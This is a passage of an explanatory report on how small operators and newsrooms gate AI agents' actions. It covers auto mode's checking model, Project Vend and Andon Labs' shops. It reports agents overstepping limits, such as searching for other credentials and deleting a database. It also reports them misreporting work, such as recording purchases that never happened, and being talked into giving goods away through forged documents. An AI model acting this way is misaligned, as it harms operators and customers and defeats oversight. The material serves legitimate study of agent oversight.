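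The delay would have worked because Crane noticed the loss quickly. He contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, and with the delay in place he could have pressed undo instead. A 48-hour delay that starts on Friday afternoon ends on Sunday afternoon, so a company that discovered the loss on Monday morning would have been too late.

Only Railway could have built the delay, but PocketOS could have protected itself in other ways. Moving the domain token to a computer the agent didn't use would have taken minutes. A nightly backup at another company would have cut the gap in its records from three months to a day at most. Crane addresses his remedies to the companies that sell these services, and his points about them are mostly fair, but small operators can't count on such changes before something goes wrong.

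### AI Pulse's limits

One person can set several of these limits with free or cheap tools. AI Pulse runs on seven agents, which collect news about AI, write and edit articles, draft social media posts, track the readership, score the results and direct the strategy. They run as scheduled tasks in Claude Code, which the owner's existing subscription covers. The site's only other cost is about $12 a year for its web address.

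The system stops any agent that exceeds its time limit, which is 15 minutes for the one that collects news and 30 for the one that writes. Each agent can read the other agents' folders but can save files only in its own, so the writing agent can use the day's research but can't alter it. Agents may not delete files or send data to outside services, and a person has to approve everything before publication.

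The ban on deletion is weaker than it looks because the agents may overwrite existing files, so one could destroy an article by replacing it with a blank page. The site uses git, so the owner can retrieve any version saved there, but an agent could overwrite a new draft before anyone saves it. AI Pulse doesn't explain how it enforces the folder rule. The computer's file permissions may block agents from writing elsewhere, but if the rule is only a line in each agent's prompt, it is an instruction that an agent could disobey, like Lemkin's freeze.

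AI Pulse says it designed its safeguards to prevent another $47,000 loop, but the ones it lists don't include a spending cap. The time limits and the subscription probably do the most to limit spending. The description dates from the site's first days, when it had ten articles and almost no readers, so it is evidence that a hobbyist can set such limits, but not that they have prevented any harm.

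### The pressure to widen permissions

AI Pulse lists human approval before publication among its safety measures, but it also counts having to upload finished articles by hand as an unsolved problem. It plans to reduce oversight as the system proves reliable. Narrow permissions make an agent less useful, so operators always have a reason to widen them, and the limits may not last beyond the first few weeks. A bad experience doesn't necessarily change this. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reported that Lemkin was still using Replit after the deletion and was pleased with what he called "mega improvements".

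Some jobs need broad permissions. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, says that an agent working like a developer will often need a full computer to download code, build it and run test servers. It recommends isolating that computer from everything else. The agent can then install or delete anything there, as long as nobody copies valuable keys onto it. Cloudflare sells such computers, so it has an interest in the argument, but the argument is sound. Cloudflare also acknowledges that operators would find this hard to do themselves, since they may need many machines at short notice and don't want to pay for idle ones.

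Another approach is to leave permissions fairly broad and make the agent's actions easy to reverse. Abdelwahab advises operators to "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". Replit does something similar by taking snapshots of an app's files and database, which *Inside Replit's Snapshot Engine*, by Brewster and Chávez, presents as a way to make an agent's work reversible. With this approach, the operator doesn't have to predict which permissions a task will need.

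SaaStr recommends starting an agent with minimal permissions and widening them as it proves reliable, and AI Pulse plans to do something similar. But a month of good work on ordinary tasks is weak evidence of how an agent will act in an unusual situation. PocketOS's agent was doing a routine task when it hit a credential mismatch. It is safer to widen access for one job and revoke it afterwards. Short-lived tokens help because they expire even if the operator forgets to revoke them.

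Small operators mostly keep the provider's default settings. Replit's separate databases protect even users who have never thought about the issue, whereas Railway's narrower tokens didn't protect PocketOS because it didn't know to choose one. A safe default probably helps a six-person company more than a long list of good options.

Isolation and undo work poorly for agents whose job is to affect other people. The lamp shop's agent can't pay a refund inside a test copy, and restoring a snapshot won't unsend an email that a customer has read. For those actions, the shop can cap the amount or have a person approve them first.

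## How an agent's actions are approved

An operator can set up an approval gate, which holds an agent's action, such as sending a refund or an email, until a person, a fixed rule or another agent approves it. At the lamp shop, the software that carries out the model's requests would hold the £48 refund and show it to an employee. If the employee approved it, the software would pass the refund to the payment service. If the employee refused, the software would send the refusal back to the model as text, and the model might ask the customer for a photo of the lamp instead.

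### Kinds of gate

Under the strictest arrangement, a person approves every action. Claude Code worked this way by default until August 2026, showing the user each command before running it. The approver sees the exact command but can't always tell what it will do. If PocketOS had required this kind of approval, the approver would have seen a command to delete one storage volume, with no indication that the volume also held the backups. Because requests arrive one at a time, it is also hard to notice when several harmless steps add up to a harmful one, and people tend to stop reading the requests after dozens of them.

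An operator can instead use review by exception, in which a person approves only certain actions, usually those that are expensive or hard to undo. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer named Kai who lets Claude Code do all his coding without asking him. When it reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he switches back to manual approval and reads each review before approving it. With fewer requests, the approver has time to look into each one. However, nobody checks a dangerous action if the operator didn't list it as needing approval.

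A fixed procedure can approve an agent's actions without a person. The lamp shop's software could refuse any refund until the agent has found the order, confirmed the delivery date and attached a photo. But the software would check only that each field holds the right type of information, so a photo of somebody else's cracked lamp would pass. If the procedure is written only in the agent's instructions, the agent can also skip it.

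A second agent can read the customer's message as well as the form, and might notice that the photo shows a different lamp. It sees only what the operator's software sends it. It fails when it shares the weaknesses of the agent it is checking or relies on that agent's account of events.

Finally, a person can check after the agent has acted, as Merket does with RuntimeWire's low-risk stories. Results, such as a published page or a bank statement, are often easier to judge than a command. But checking afterwards can only shorten the time a mistake goes uncorrected, and it's the easiest kind of check to put off.

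### A day's approvals at the lamp shop

Suppose the shop's agent makes 100 requests a day. If an employee spends 30 seconds on each, approving them takes 50 minutes. If only five are irreversible, and the employee checks just those for five minutes each, the work takes 25 minutes. Five minutes is enough time to open the order behind a refund, look at the photo and see whether the same customer claimed for a broken lamp last month.

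| Arrangement | Time per day | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves all 100 requests | 50 minutes | Whatever 30 seconds won't reveal, such as whether the lamp was really broken |
| A person approves the five irreversible ones | 25 minutes | The other 95, and any irreversible action missing from the list |
| A fixed procedure | None, once somebody has written it | Cases its author didn't foresee, and false information in the right format |
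| A second agent | None, unless it refers cases to a person | Mistakes that both agents make |
| A person reads the log that evening, at ten seconds an entry | About 17 minutes | Nothing in the log, but the money has already gone |

A mistake in one of the 95 unchecked requests can still affect the five that an employee checks. If the agent has looked up the wrong order, the employee will notice only by opening the order instead of relying on the agent's summary.

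The 25 minutes is also an estimate for an ordinary day. If a lorryload of lamps arrives broken and 40 customers want refunds, checking them at five minutes each takes more than three hours. The employee will then either keep customers waiting or speed up, and a check that takes 30 seconds per refund is no better than the one it replaced.

### How closely people check

Most of the data on human approvers come from Anthropic and concern programmers using Claude Code. In February 2026 the company published an analysis of millions of interactions. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work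 steps compared with 5% for new users.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each step, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's report, cautions that manual approval was the default setting, so some of the change may only reflect users eventually switching it off.

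Interruptions are also a poor measure of mistakes caught. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases), but in 17% of cases they did so because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some stopped it because they already had what they needed. On Anthropic's public API, where businesses build their own agents, a person had some oversight of 87% of the actions in simple tasks such as editing a line of code, but only 67% in complex ones such as writing a compiler. People therefore seem to supervise least where mistakes are hardest to spot, although long tasks also have more steps to supervise.

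When people are asked to approve an action, they nearly always do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93% of requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the share at 97%. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so these rates alone don't prove carelessness. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for whole tasks. A plan is easier to judge than a single command. People also reject plans because they prefer a different approach, so users probably spotted a danger in only some of the plans they rejected.

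By June 2026, almost half of the people who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. The rule often covered any program written in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same as exempting everything, since a Python program can also delete files. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Anthropic also ran a controlled test of human approval with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. The testers did coding work in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same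 1,053 commands (89%).

Anthropic reports that people caught just six commands that the automated check let through. Requiring both a person and the check to approve every command would have stopped 943, barely more than the check stopped alone.

The test may understate what a careful operator would catch. The testers were working on somebody else's project and had nothing to lose, whereas the owner of the lamp shop would be approving payments from the shop's own account. Anthropic was also about to make the automated check its default, so the result suited the company. Still, neither point easily explains the decline over a session, and an owner approving the eightieth request of the day has probably become less attentive too.

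### A model as the approver

Anthropic calls the automated check auto mode. Since 14 August 2026 it has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of the company's individual and team plans. Routine steps, such as reading files or editing them inside the project, go ahead. A separate model examines the rest and blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed at systems outside the user's own. Claude then usually looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval.

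The checking model receives the user's messages and the commands that the agent wants to run. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't use them to persuade the model to approve a command. The model should, for example, block an agent that gets a login error and starts searching through files for other keys. PocketOS's agent did much the same before it deleted the database.

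Auto mode still let through 116 of the dangerous commands in the controlled test, about one in nine. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had detected the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up some code hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the code's history. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later attacked the system with invented cases, and Anthropic's fixes cut the miss rate on those from 12% to 7%.

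Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. This is weaker evidence than the controlled test because users chose their own mode, and people doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

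For a small operator, a separate checking model is probably better than a tired person clicking through commands. A rested person who looks carefully at five refunds is probably better than the model, though nobody seems to have tested this directly.

### Project Vend's losing month

Project Vend, the best-documented small business run by an agent, tried most of these gates at some point. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, put a Claude model in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* covers the first month or so, when the model was Claude Sonnet 3.7 and was called Claudius.

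Claudius had a starting balance and instructions to make a profit. It could search the web, keep notes, and talk to customers on Slack. It could also email Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the fridge and acted as the wholesaler without telling the model. Claudius could set prices and grant discounts without anyone's approval.

The customers, Anthropic employees, soon found they could talk Claudius into bargains. It handed out discount codes, let other people use them to renegotiate prices afterwards, and gave some goods away. One employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a heavy metal, and others then wanted their own. Claudius quoted prices for the cubes without looking up their cost and sold them at a loss, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

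Claudius also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs about $15 online, it said it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero, which staff could get for free from a fridge next to the shop. When an employee asked why it offered a staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

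Between 31 March and 1 April it also described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist, and said it would deliver goods in person wearing a blue blazer. When employees pointed out that it had no body, it tried to email Anthropic's security team. Anthropic never found out what triggered this.

Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius. It suspected that a model trained to be helpful gives in too easily to customers, and thought better tools and firmer instructions would fix many of the other problems.

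### Procedures and an AI chief executive

For the second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. *Project Vend* (December 2025) explains that Anthropic also gave Claudius a system for tracking customers and orders, a proper web browser, and an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. Claudius could now send payment links and collect payment before ordering. It still couldn't pay suppliers, so a person had to approve each purchase.

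Anthropic also instructed Claudius to research prices and delivery times before answering requests for new products. In phase one, it had tended to reply at once with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Under the new instructions, prices rose and waits got longer, but the quotes were realistic.

Anthropic added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Seymour set sales targets and told Claudius in one message that all financial decisions required its approval. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away halved. Seymour refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of a customer, but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which cost the shop the full value of the sale. Some nights the two agents chatted until morning, exchanging messages about "eternal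 transcendence".

The shop grew to four machines, two in San Francisco and one each in New York and London, and loss-making weeks mostly disappeared. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, Anthropic's chart shows steady weekly profits from October 2025. A third agent, Clothius, designed branded goods, including stress balls that earned a margin of more than 40%. The shop's branded hats sold at a 50% loss.

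Anthropic credits the procedures more than the chief executive, Seymour, and thinks the shop may have made money in spite of him. Seymour ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots, so he tended to approve the same bad ideas. The figures on refunds and credits support this, since much of the generosity seems to have shifted between categories rather than stopped. Anthropic watched the shop closely, so its judgement is plausible, but it never tested the changes separately. The models, tools and instructions all improved during the same months, and employees had begun to tire of haggling, which would have helped the shop whatever its procedures.

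The procedures did not require the agents to check whether a deal was legal, and they nearly entered into an illegal one. An employee offered a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and Seymour both liked the idea and researched suppliers and prices, as the procedures required. Seymour had drafted terms for 400 pounds when another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. Anthropic acknowledges that the agents still needed a lot of human help, both to stock shelves and to get out of situations like this one.

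### The Wall Street Journal's test

In late 2025 the Wall Street Journal's newsroom ran its own machine for three weeks. Joanna Stern wrote about the results for the newspaper, and To Vima republished her article.

The Journal began with the older version of Claudius, which followed its rules while only a few people could message it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the channel. One took more than 140 messages to persuade Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a day of free goods. Another accused it of breaking a made-up company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat and demanded that it stop charging, and it cut every price to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, all of which it gave away. By then the business was more than $1,000 in debt.

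After a week the Journal switched to the newer version, with Seymour Cash in charge. At first Claudius refused discounts and special orders. Then the journalist who had invented the Soviet story sent Claudius a forged company document and minutes of a board meeting that had never happened. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour's power to approve things and stopped all sales for profit. Claudius passed this on to Seymour, who accepted it after they discussed it, and everything was free again.

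Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the model lost track of its instructions because the long conversations had filled its context window, the limited amount of text it can work with at once. That may be part of the explanation, but Seymour also learned of the supposed vote from the agent it was meant to supervise, and a larger context window wouldn't fix that. Auto mode avoids this mistake by keeping the agent's explanations away from the approver. A shop could also require the owner's login to change who approves what, so that no document a customer sends can do it.

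Stern called the experiment a disaster, while Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team responsible, saw a list of things to fix. Both views are fair. Few shops have 70 customers trying to bankrupt them for fun, but on the open internet a single customer who wants a free PlayStation is enough to cause a loss.

### Andon Labs' shops and cafés

Andon Labs later opened larger businesses with AI managers. In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), co-founder Lukas Petersson says of the original machine, "I don't actually think humans can do much better," but concedes that shops and cafés are messier.

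The Stockholm café opened in April 2026 under Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini model. Mona began capably, arranging electricity and internet, advertising for staff and obtaining permits for outdoor seating. It then ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered too late for the baristas to make sandwiches. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports sales of $5,700 by mid-May and spending of more than $16,000 from a $21,000 budget. Andon Labs attributed some of the spending to set-up costs.

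By November the set-up costs were long past, but customers made fewer than ten purchases on most days. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that the fees for running the model matched or exceeded the takings on many days.

An Andon Labs employee said Mona placed the odd orders because it forgets what it has bought once the record drops out of its context window. A fixed procedure can catch this kind of mistake. Ordinary software could compare each new order with the past month's deliveries and hold anything far above normal use. This check would require no judgement, and nobody would have to approve routine orders such as the usual bread.

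Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by an agent called Luna, also opened in April. In August Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it had written and needed a reminder before it acted. Andon Labs, which formally employs the shop's workers, had promised that nobody's livelihood would depend on an AI's judgement alone, so it could hardly leave a dismissal entirely to Luna.

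*That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee* (Barmann, 2026) describes the shop as having no clear purpose except to market Andon Labs. An SFGate reporter who visited found no customers and a business losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). We can't learn much about approval gates from the lack of customers, because a shop with good gates can still sell things people don't want. We can learn more from these businesses about what agents forget.

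Some old tricks no longer work on at least some agents. Before a conference in June, about 25 Fortune journalists tested an Andon Labs agent called Vendo by asking it to buy things for the event. One sent a forged letter on hotel stationery that told it to treat a request as official, and Vendo refused. But with dozens of requests to handle, it recorded some items as bought when they weren't, then ordered everything the night before. A person reading only Vendo's notes would have seen nothing wrong, but checking them against the suppliers' receipts would have exposed the problem days earlier.

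### Why agents in teams check less

Seymour Cash was a single agent that checked one other agent. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied larger groups by comparing single Claude agents with teams running on the same model. In the main set-up, a project-manager agent divided a programming job among eight coding agents.

One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient or less. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and money. In the test group of 100 patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them, the minimum needed to reach 95%, at $4,000 each and sending everyone else home at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 a patient.

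Teams prioritised money much more than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for those written by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five or less for the remaining two. But greater capability didn't consistently widen the gap, as Mythos Preview had the smallest one on a second job, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation.

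Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap between teams and single agents to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Each coding agent in a team had its own part of the program. Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they found fewer of its dangers, and they were less likely to fix the ones they found. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the difference on the sepsis job, but the link was weaker on the news job.

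Operators usually want an agent to stay within its assigned task, because one that rewrites other agents' work whenever it sees fit would be hard to control. But if every agent does only its own part, nobody checks whether the parts work safely together.

Adding approval gates had surprisingly little effect. In some versions, each piece of work had to wait for review by a dedicated agent, a fellow coder or the project manager. Instructions to consider the safety of the whole system didn't make the reviews reliable, and on the sepsis job, telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety didn't either.

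In the most dependable remedy, the project manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing the work and put one coder in charge of the finished system's safety, with the power to change any file. On the sepsis job, this raised the share of cases caught by about 32 percentage points over an ordinary team. The safety lead alone added 26 points, and the written requirements alone added 15. Having a safety lead made the team more likely to test the finished program. The written requirements didn't increase testing, and seem to have worked by making each coder more cautious.

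The experiment used only Claude models, on jobs that forced a choice between two goals. It also treated a single agent's choice as the standard to aim for, which is reasonable for sepsis but wouldn't always be. A lamp shop with one agent doesn't have this problem, but AI Pulse, which has seven, might. A safety lead there would need to change every agent's work, but the site lets each agent save files only in its own folder. Letting the lead read everything and block publication, but not edit, would probably keep most of the benefit, though Srinivasan and colleagues didn't test that version.

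### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

Amazon, a large operator, publicly faced the same question in March 2026 after a run of failures on its shopping website, including one that lasted six hours and prevented customers from checking out. The Financial Times reported that an internal briefing linked a trend of incidents to AI-assisted changes. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* relays the newspaper's report that, in response, junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for such changes.

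Amazon denies introducing a new approval requirement for engineers who use AI tools. It says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. But *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes documents in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge, wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the site. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that the temporary measures covered about 335 systems that directly affect customers.

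Both accounts could be largely true. A rule that slows every change to 335 important systems will also slow AI-assisted changes, even if the rule isn't about AI. It would also be a form of review by exception, with changes selected for review by what they could break instead of by who or what wrote them. That seems the better design, because an approver can't always tell how much of a change came from an AI tool.

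Amazon confirms that it introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems at AWS, its cloud-computing business, after one service was interrupted in December 2025. The Financial Times had blamed the interruption on an AI agent. The Stack points out that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access by agents as well as by people.

In the only website incident that Amazon connects to AI, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Requiring approval for the tool's actions would not have caught the mistake, because the engineer made the change.

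## How automated newsrooms decide what to publish

A news site's most important approval gate comes just before publication. An editor can correct a story afterwards, but many people who read the first version will never see the correction. One person with a team of agents can publish more than they have time to check, so they have to decide which stories to check before publication and which to publish unchecked. *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (Kahn, 2026) cites a database that lists about 30 such newsrooms worldwide. RuntimeWire is one of the easiest to study because its founder, Ryan Merket, has described how it works and shared many of its figures.

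### A story's route through RuntimeWire

Merket launched the site on 15 May 2026 to cover start-ups, funding and AI. In a post that month, Merket described a process that runs day and night. Every 30 seconds a program checks which sources are due for another visit. The sources include news feeds, web pages and lists of accounts on X and Threads. When the program finds a post on X, it saves the author's whole thread, up to about 50 posts, because the first post often leaves out the context. It puts every item into a database table called "ingested_stories", with a rough guess at the category.

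A model acting as assignment editor then goes through up to 25 items at a time. It removes duplicates, drops anything older than about 48 hours, and tries to tell real news from reworded press releases. When Merket wrote the post, the assignment editor was GPT-5 mini, a small, fast model. Another agent, the reporter, writes up the items that are left, and a third works as the copy desk. The software then adds links to the companies and people in the story and publishes it at once or queues it.

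RuntimeWire produced its best-known story differently. In August, OpenAI gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas about how its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Merket wasn't there, but according to Gizmodo's *An AI-Powered News Site Scooped Human Journalists. Now What?*, he saw a photo of the event on X that included a QR code for the live captions. He captured the transcript and gave it to his agents, which compared it with official material and existing records of the incident. Merket decided the disclosure was news, and the first version appeared about six minutes after he submitted the transcript. WIRED, which had a reporter covering the talk, published more than three hours later.

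In *A replay of the "are bloggers journalists?" debate but with AI*, the technology journalist Ingram found the story clear, comprehensive and better than many that people write. WIRED noticed a typo under the headline and thought the story focused too much on the agents rebuilding a message board, when the bigger surprise was that they had created one.

Ingram puts the story's length at 1,500 words, which takes about six minutes to read. If the first version was close to that length, Merket can't have read it properly before it went out, because the research, writing and any review all had to fit within six minutes. He had judged the source and the news value, and the agents were responsible for the wording. An editor reading the text would have had a chance to fix both of the things WIRED complained about.

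### The low-risk rule

Merket may read a story only after publication if the agents rate its legal risk as low. Legal risk here mostly means the chance of a lawsuit, typically for defamation, which is a false statement that damages a person's or company's reputation. Presumably, RuntimeWire's report on X suing a former manager over alleged bribery would rate high, while its stories on a biotech start-up's funding round and an update to Microsoft's Copilot would rate low.

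The rule makes sense for a one-person publisher, who could lose everything in a single lawsuit. But a story can be badly wrong without giving anyone grounds to sue. If an agent reports that a start-up raised $40 million when it raised $4 million, the founders may be pleased, but someone deciding whether to take a job there would overestimate how long the money will last. The harbour town's site could list a public meeting about flood defences a day late, causing residents to miss it, without any legal risk.

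The rating also depends on a draft that other agents wrote. If the reporter agent attributes a quote to the wrong executive in a routine product story, the text may give no sign of the error.

Stories must pass tests of accuracy as well as legal risk. Merket told Kahn that a story "still gets held if the evidence is thin", or if the system can't verify an account or attribute a central fact. These tests should catch some mistakes that the legal test would miss, but for stories that Merket doesn't see first, agents apply them to other agents' work.

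### How many stories appear unread

Merket told Ingram that RuntimeWire published 1,627 articles in its first 11 weeks, or about 21 a day. Salkever writes in *What if agentic AI is better at the news than humans* that, according to RuntimeWire, Merket made the final decision on roughly six in ten stories over a recent month. If that share also held during the first 11 weeks, he decided on about 13 stories a day, and RuntimeWire published about eight a day without anyone reading them first.

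The estimate of eight is rough because the two figures cover different periods. Merket may also have approved some stories without reading them closely, as he probably did with the Black Hat story.

RuntimeWire's public descriptions of its process are less precise. Gizmodo quotes its ethics page as saying that "the pipeline starts and ends with people", and Merket told Ingram by email that a human editor makes the final decision. But by RuntimeWire's own count, Merket spots about half of the stories and software finds the rest. The AI editor makes the final decision on about four in ten.

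Merket once ran the site by text message while camping in Big Bend National Park. It published just over 80 articles that week, a little over half the usual number. One week isn't much evidence, but the drop fits the claim that about half the stories start with him. It also suggests that the rest of the system keeps publishing when he has little time to read.

RuntimeWire is probably far less selective than another of Merket's numbers suggests. Ingram reports that the site published only 2.3% of the 71,796 stories "written" in those 11 weeks, but these were almost certainly collected items, such as feed entries and threads on X, many of them about the same events. If they had been finished articles, the agents would have written more than 900 a day and thrown nearly all of them away. In Merket's description of the software, everything the program collects goes into the table of "ingested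 stories", and the agents write a story only after the assignment editor has picked it.

So the 2.3% mostly reflects how much noise there is on the internet and doesn't show how often RuntimeWire's agents reject a finished draft. At Moj Kraj, a Croatian site covering more than 124 localities, developer Tihomir Jauk scores drafts on neutrality and other qualities, and only 20 to 30 of about 100 a day pass (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news*).

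### Where other newsrooms put the gate

Other publishers use different rules to decide what a person must read. The table relies on their own accounts in RCTV's *AI Policy* (2026), ARX's *Editorial Policy* (2026), RunAgentRun's *How We Built an Agent-Run News Site in 24 Hours* (2026) and interviews with the people in charge. The interviews in Kahn's feature came with no independent check of accuracy, as Abu-Fadel points out, and neither did the policies.

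| Outlet | What a person reads before publication | What can appear unread |
|---|---|---|
| RCTV, on AI video | Stories that name living people, criticise an identified party, make legal, financial, health or safety claims, or touch the owner's other business interests | Routine industry news, explainers and round-ups |
| ARX, commentary on business AI | Drafts rated yellow or red | Drafts rated green |
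| RunAgentRun, on AI for small businesses | Anything an agent is unsure about | Other articles that pass an automated check for sources |
| Tucson Daily Brief, local news in Arizona | Higher-stakes stories, including every report on a town hall meeting | Routine items from news feeds |
| Redazione Zero, general news in Italy | Nothing | Everything that its AI checkers pass |
| Journal Métro, local news in Montreal | Every AI-written draft | Nothing |
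| Mediahuis, a European newspaper group | Every story in its experiment | Nothing |
| Cleveland.com, local news in Ohio | Every AI-written draft | Nothing |

RCTV sorts stories by their content, so its rule is fairly easy to check from outside. If a story on the site criticises a named company, a reader knows that the owner should have read it before publication. RuntimeWire's readers can't tell from a story whether the site's agents rated it as low in legal risk.

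RCTV's categories are very broad, however. Even a routine story about a funding round usually names a founder, so the same rule at RuntimeWire would send most of the site's output to Merket. RCTV's agents also have to recognise which stories fall into the categories. Names are easy to spot, but an agent can notice that a story involves the owner's other business interests only if somebody has told it what they are. The rule also leaves the decision on those stories to the owner, who has a conflict of interest and can soften or kill them. RCTV promises to disclose such connections in the article, but readers won't see the disclosure if the owner kills the story.

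ARX sells software for managing AI in large companies and publishes short commentaries on the same industry. One Claude model drafts each commentary from public sources, and a second model splits the draft into separate claims and rates each as supported, speculative or unsupported. A third, more capable model checks for dangers including defamation, invented quotes and figures, and statements that could pass for investment advice. The software combines the results into a colour rating. ARX's staff review yellow drafts and either rewrite or hold red ones. If either check breaks down, the software rates the draft red by default, so it gets more human attention.

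The software also stops producing commentary if too many drafts are waiting, the rejection rate is too high, or too many drafts come out red, and a person has to restart it. This should catch a writing model that suddenly gets worse, but it wouldn't catch a checking model that became too lenient, because fewer drafts would then be red, waiting or rejected. ARX could deal with this by also stopping the system after a week with hardly any red drafts.

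ARX's policy is inconsistent on its most important point. Near the top, ARX promises that staff review the commentary before publication, but further down it allows green drafts to be published automatically. Someone who read only the first paragraph would wrongly believe that staff review every draft.

RunAgentRun has a simpler review process. Its founder, Aaron Coates, had Claude Fable 5 build the site in June 2026 and supervise it, while a cheaper model, MiniMax-M3, does the daily research and writing. A program called a validator checks each article against set rules and blocks claims without a source. Coates approves anything the agents flag as uncertain, which takes him minutes a day. Software can easily confirm that a sentence has a link, but confirming that the linked page supports the sentence is much harder. Models also often present the mistakes that most need human review with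 complete confidence, so a process that relies on agents to flag uncertainty will miss many of them.

Five things broke on RunAgentRun's first day, and according to the site, each repair became a permanent safeguard. That is a sensible way to improve a system, but the account covers little more than the first 24 hours, so it can't show how many errors got through in the following months.

Redazione Zero has no person in the process, so it avoids some dangerous subjects. Its founder, the software developer Emilio Salmeri, banned crime and court reporting and set strict limits on health coverage, including a ban on dosage information. Two agents, one running on an Anthropic model and one on an OpenAI model, gather the news separately each morning. Using two companies' models makes it less likely that both agents will miss the same story, though both can still accept the same false report. After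 the system has chosen and written the stories, other AI models check the facts and can block publication.

Banning a subject is more dependable than asking an agent to rate each story's risk, and it takes none of Salmeri's time. But it also means readers miss some news. A local site that followed his example, for instance, couldn't report that the mayor was on trial.

The Dissent goes further than most AI newsrooms in showing readers how it made each story. Ingram reports that the site describes itself as "six desks, two editors", all named agents, and that every story has a record of which agent wrote it, which agent reviewed it and what sources it used. Ingram thinks the names might make it easier to notice when one agent behaves differently from the others. But the reviewer is also software, and most of the stories are rewrites of other outlets' work. When WIRED looked at the site, the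 agents usually named the source of a story but didn't link to it, which made the two versions slower to compare. Carrasco said he was working on that.

Daily News, a company that debuted in October 2026, turns government documents and transcripts of public meetings into articles, and lets each local editor decide how much to check. Columbia Journalism Review's *Automating local news* counts 45 papers on the company's platform. Eleven have no local editor and are labeled accordingly. After publication, an AI model scores each article on newsworthiness, sources and political leaning. Editors could learn from the scores, but the scores come too late to stop an article from being published, and the eleven automated papers have no local editor to act on them.

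### Newsrooms where people read everything

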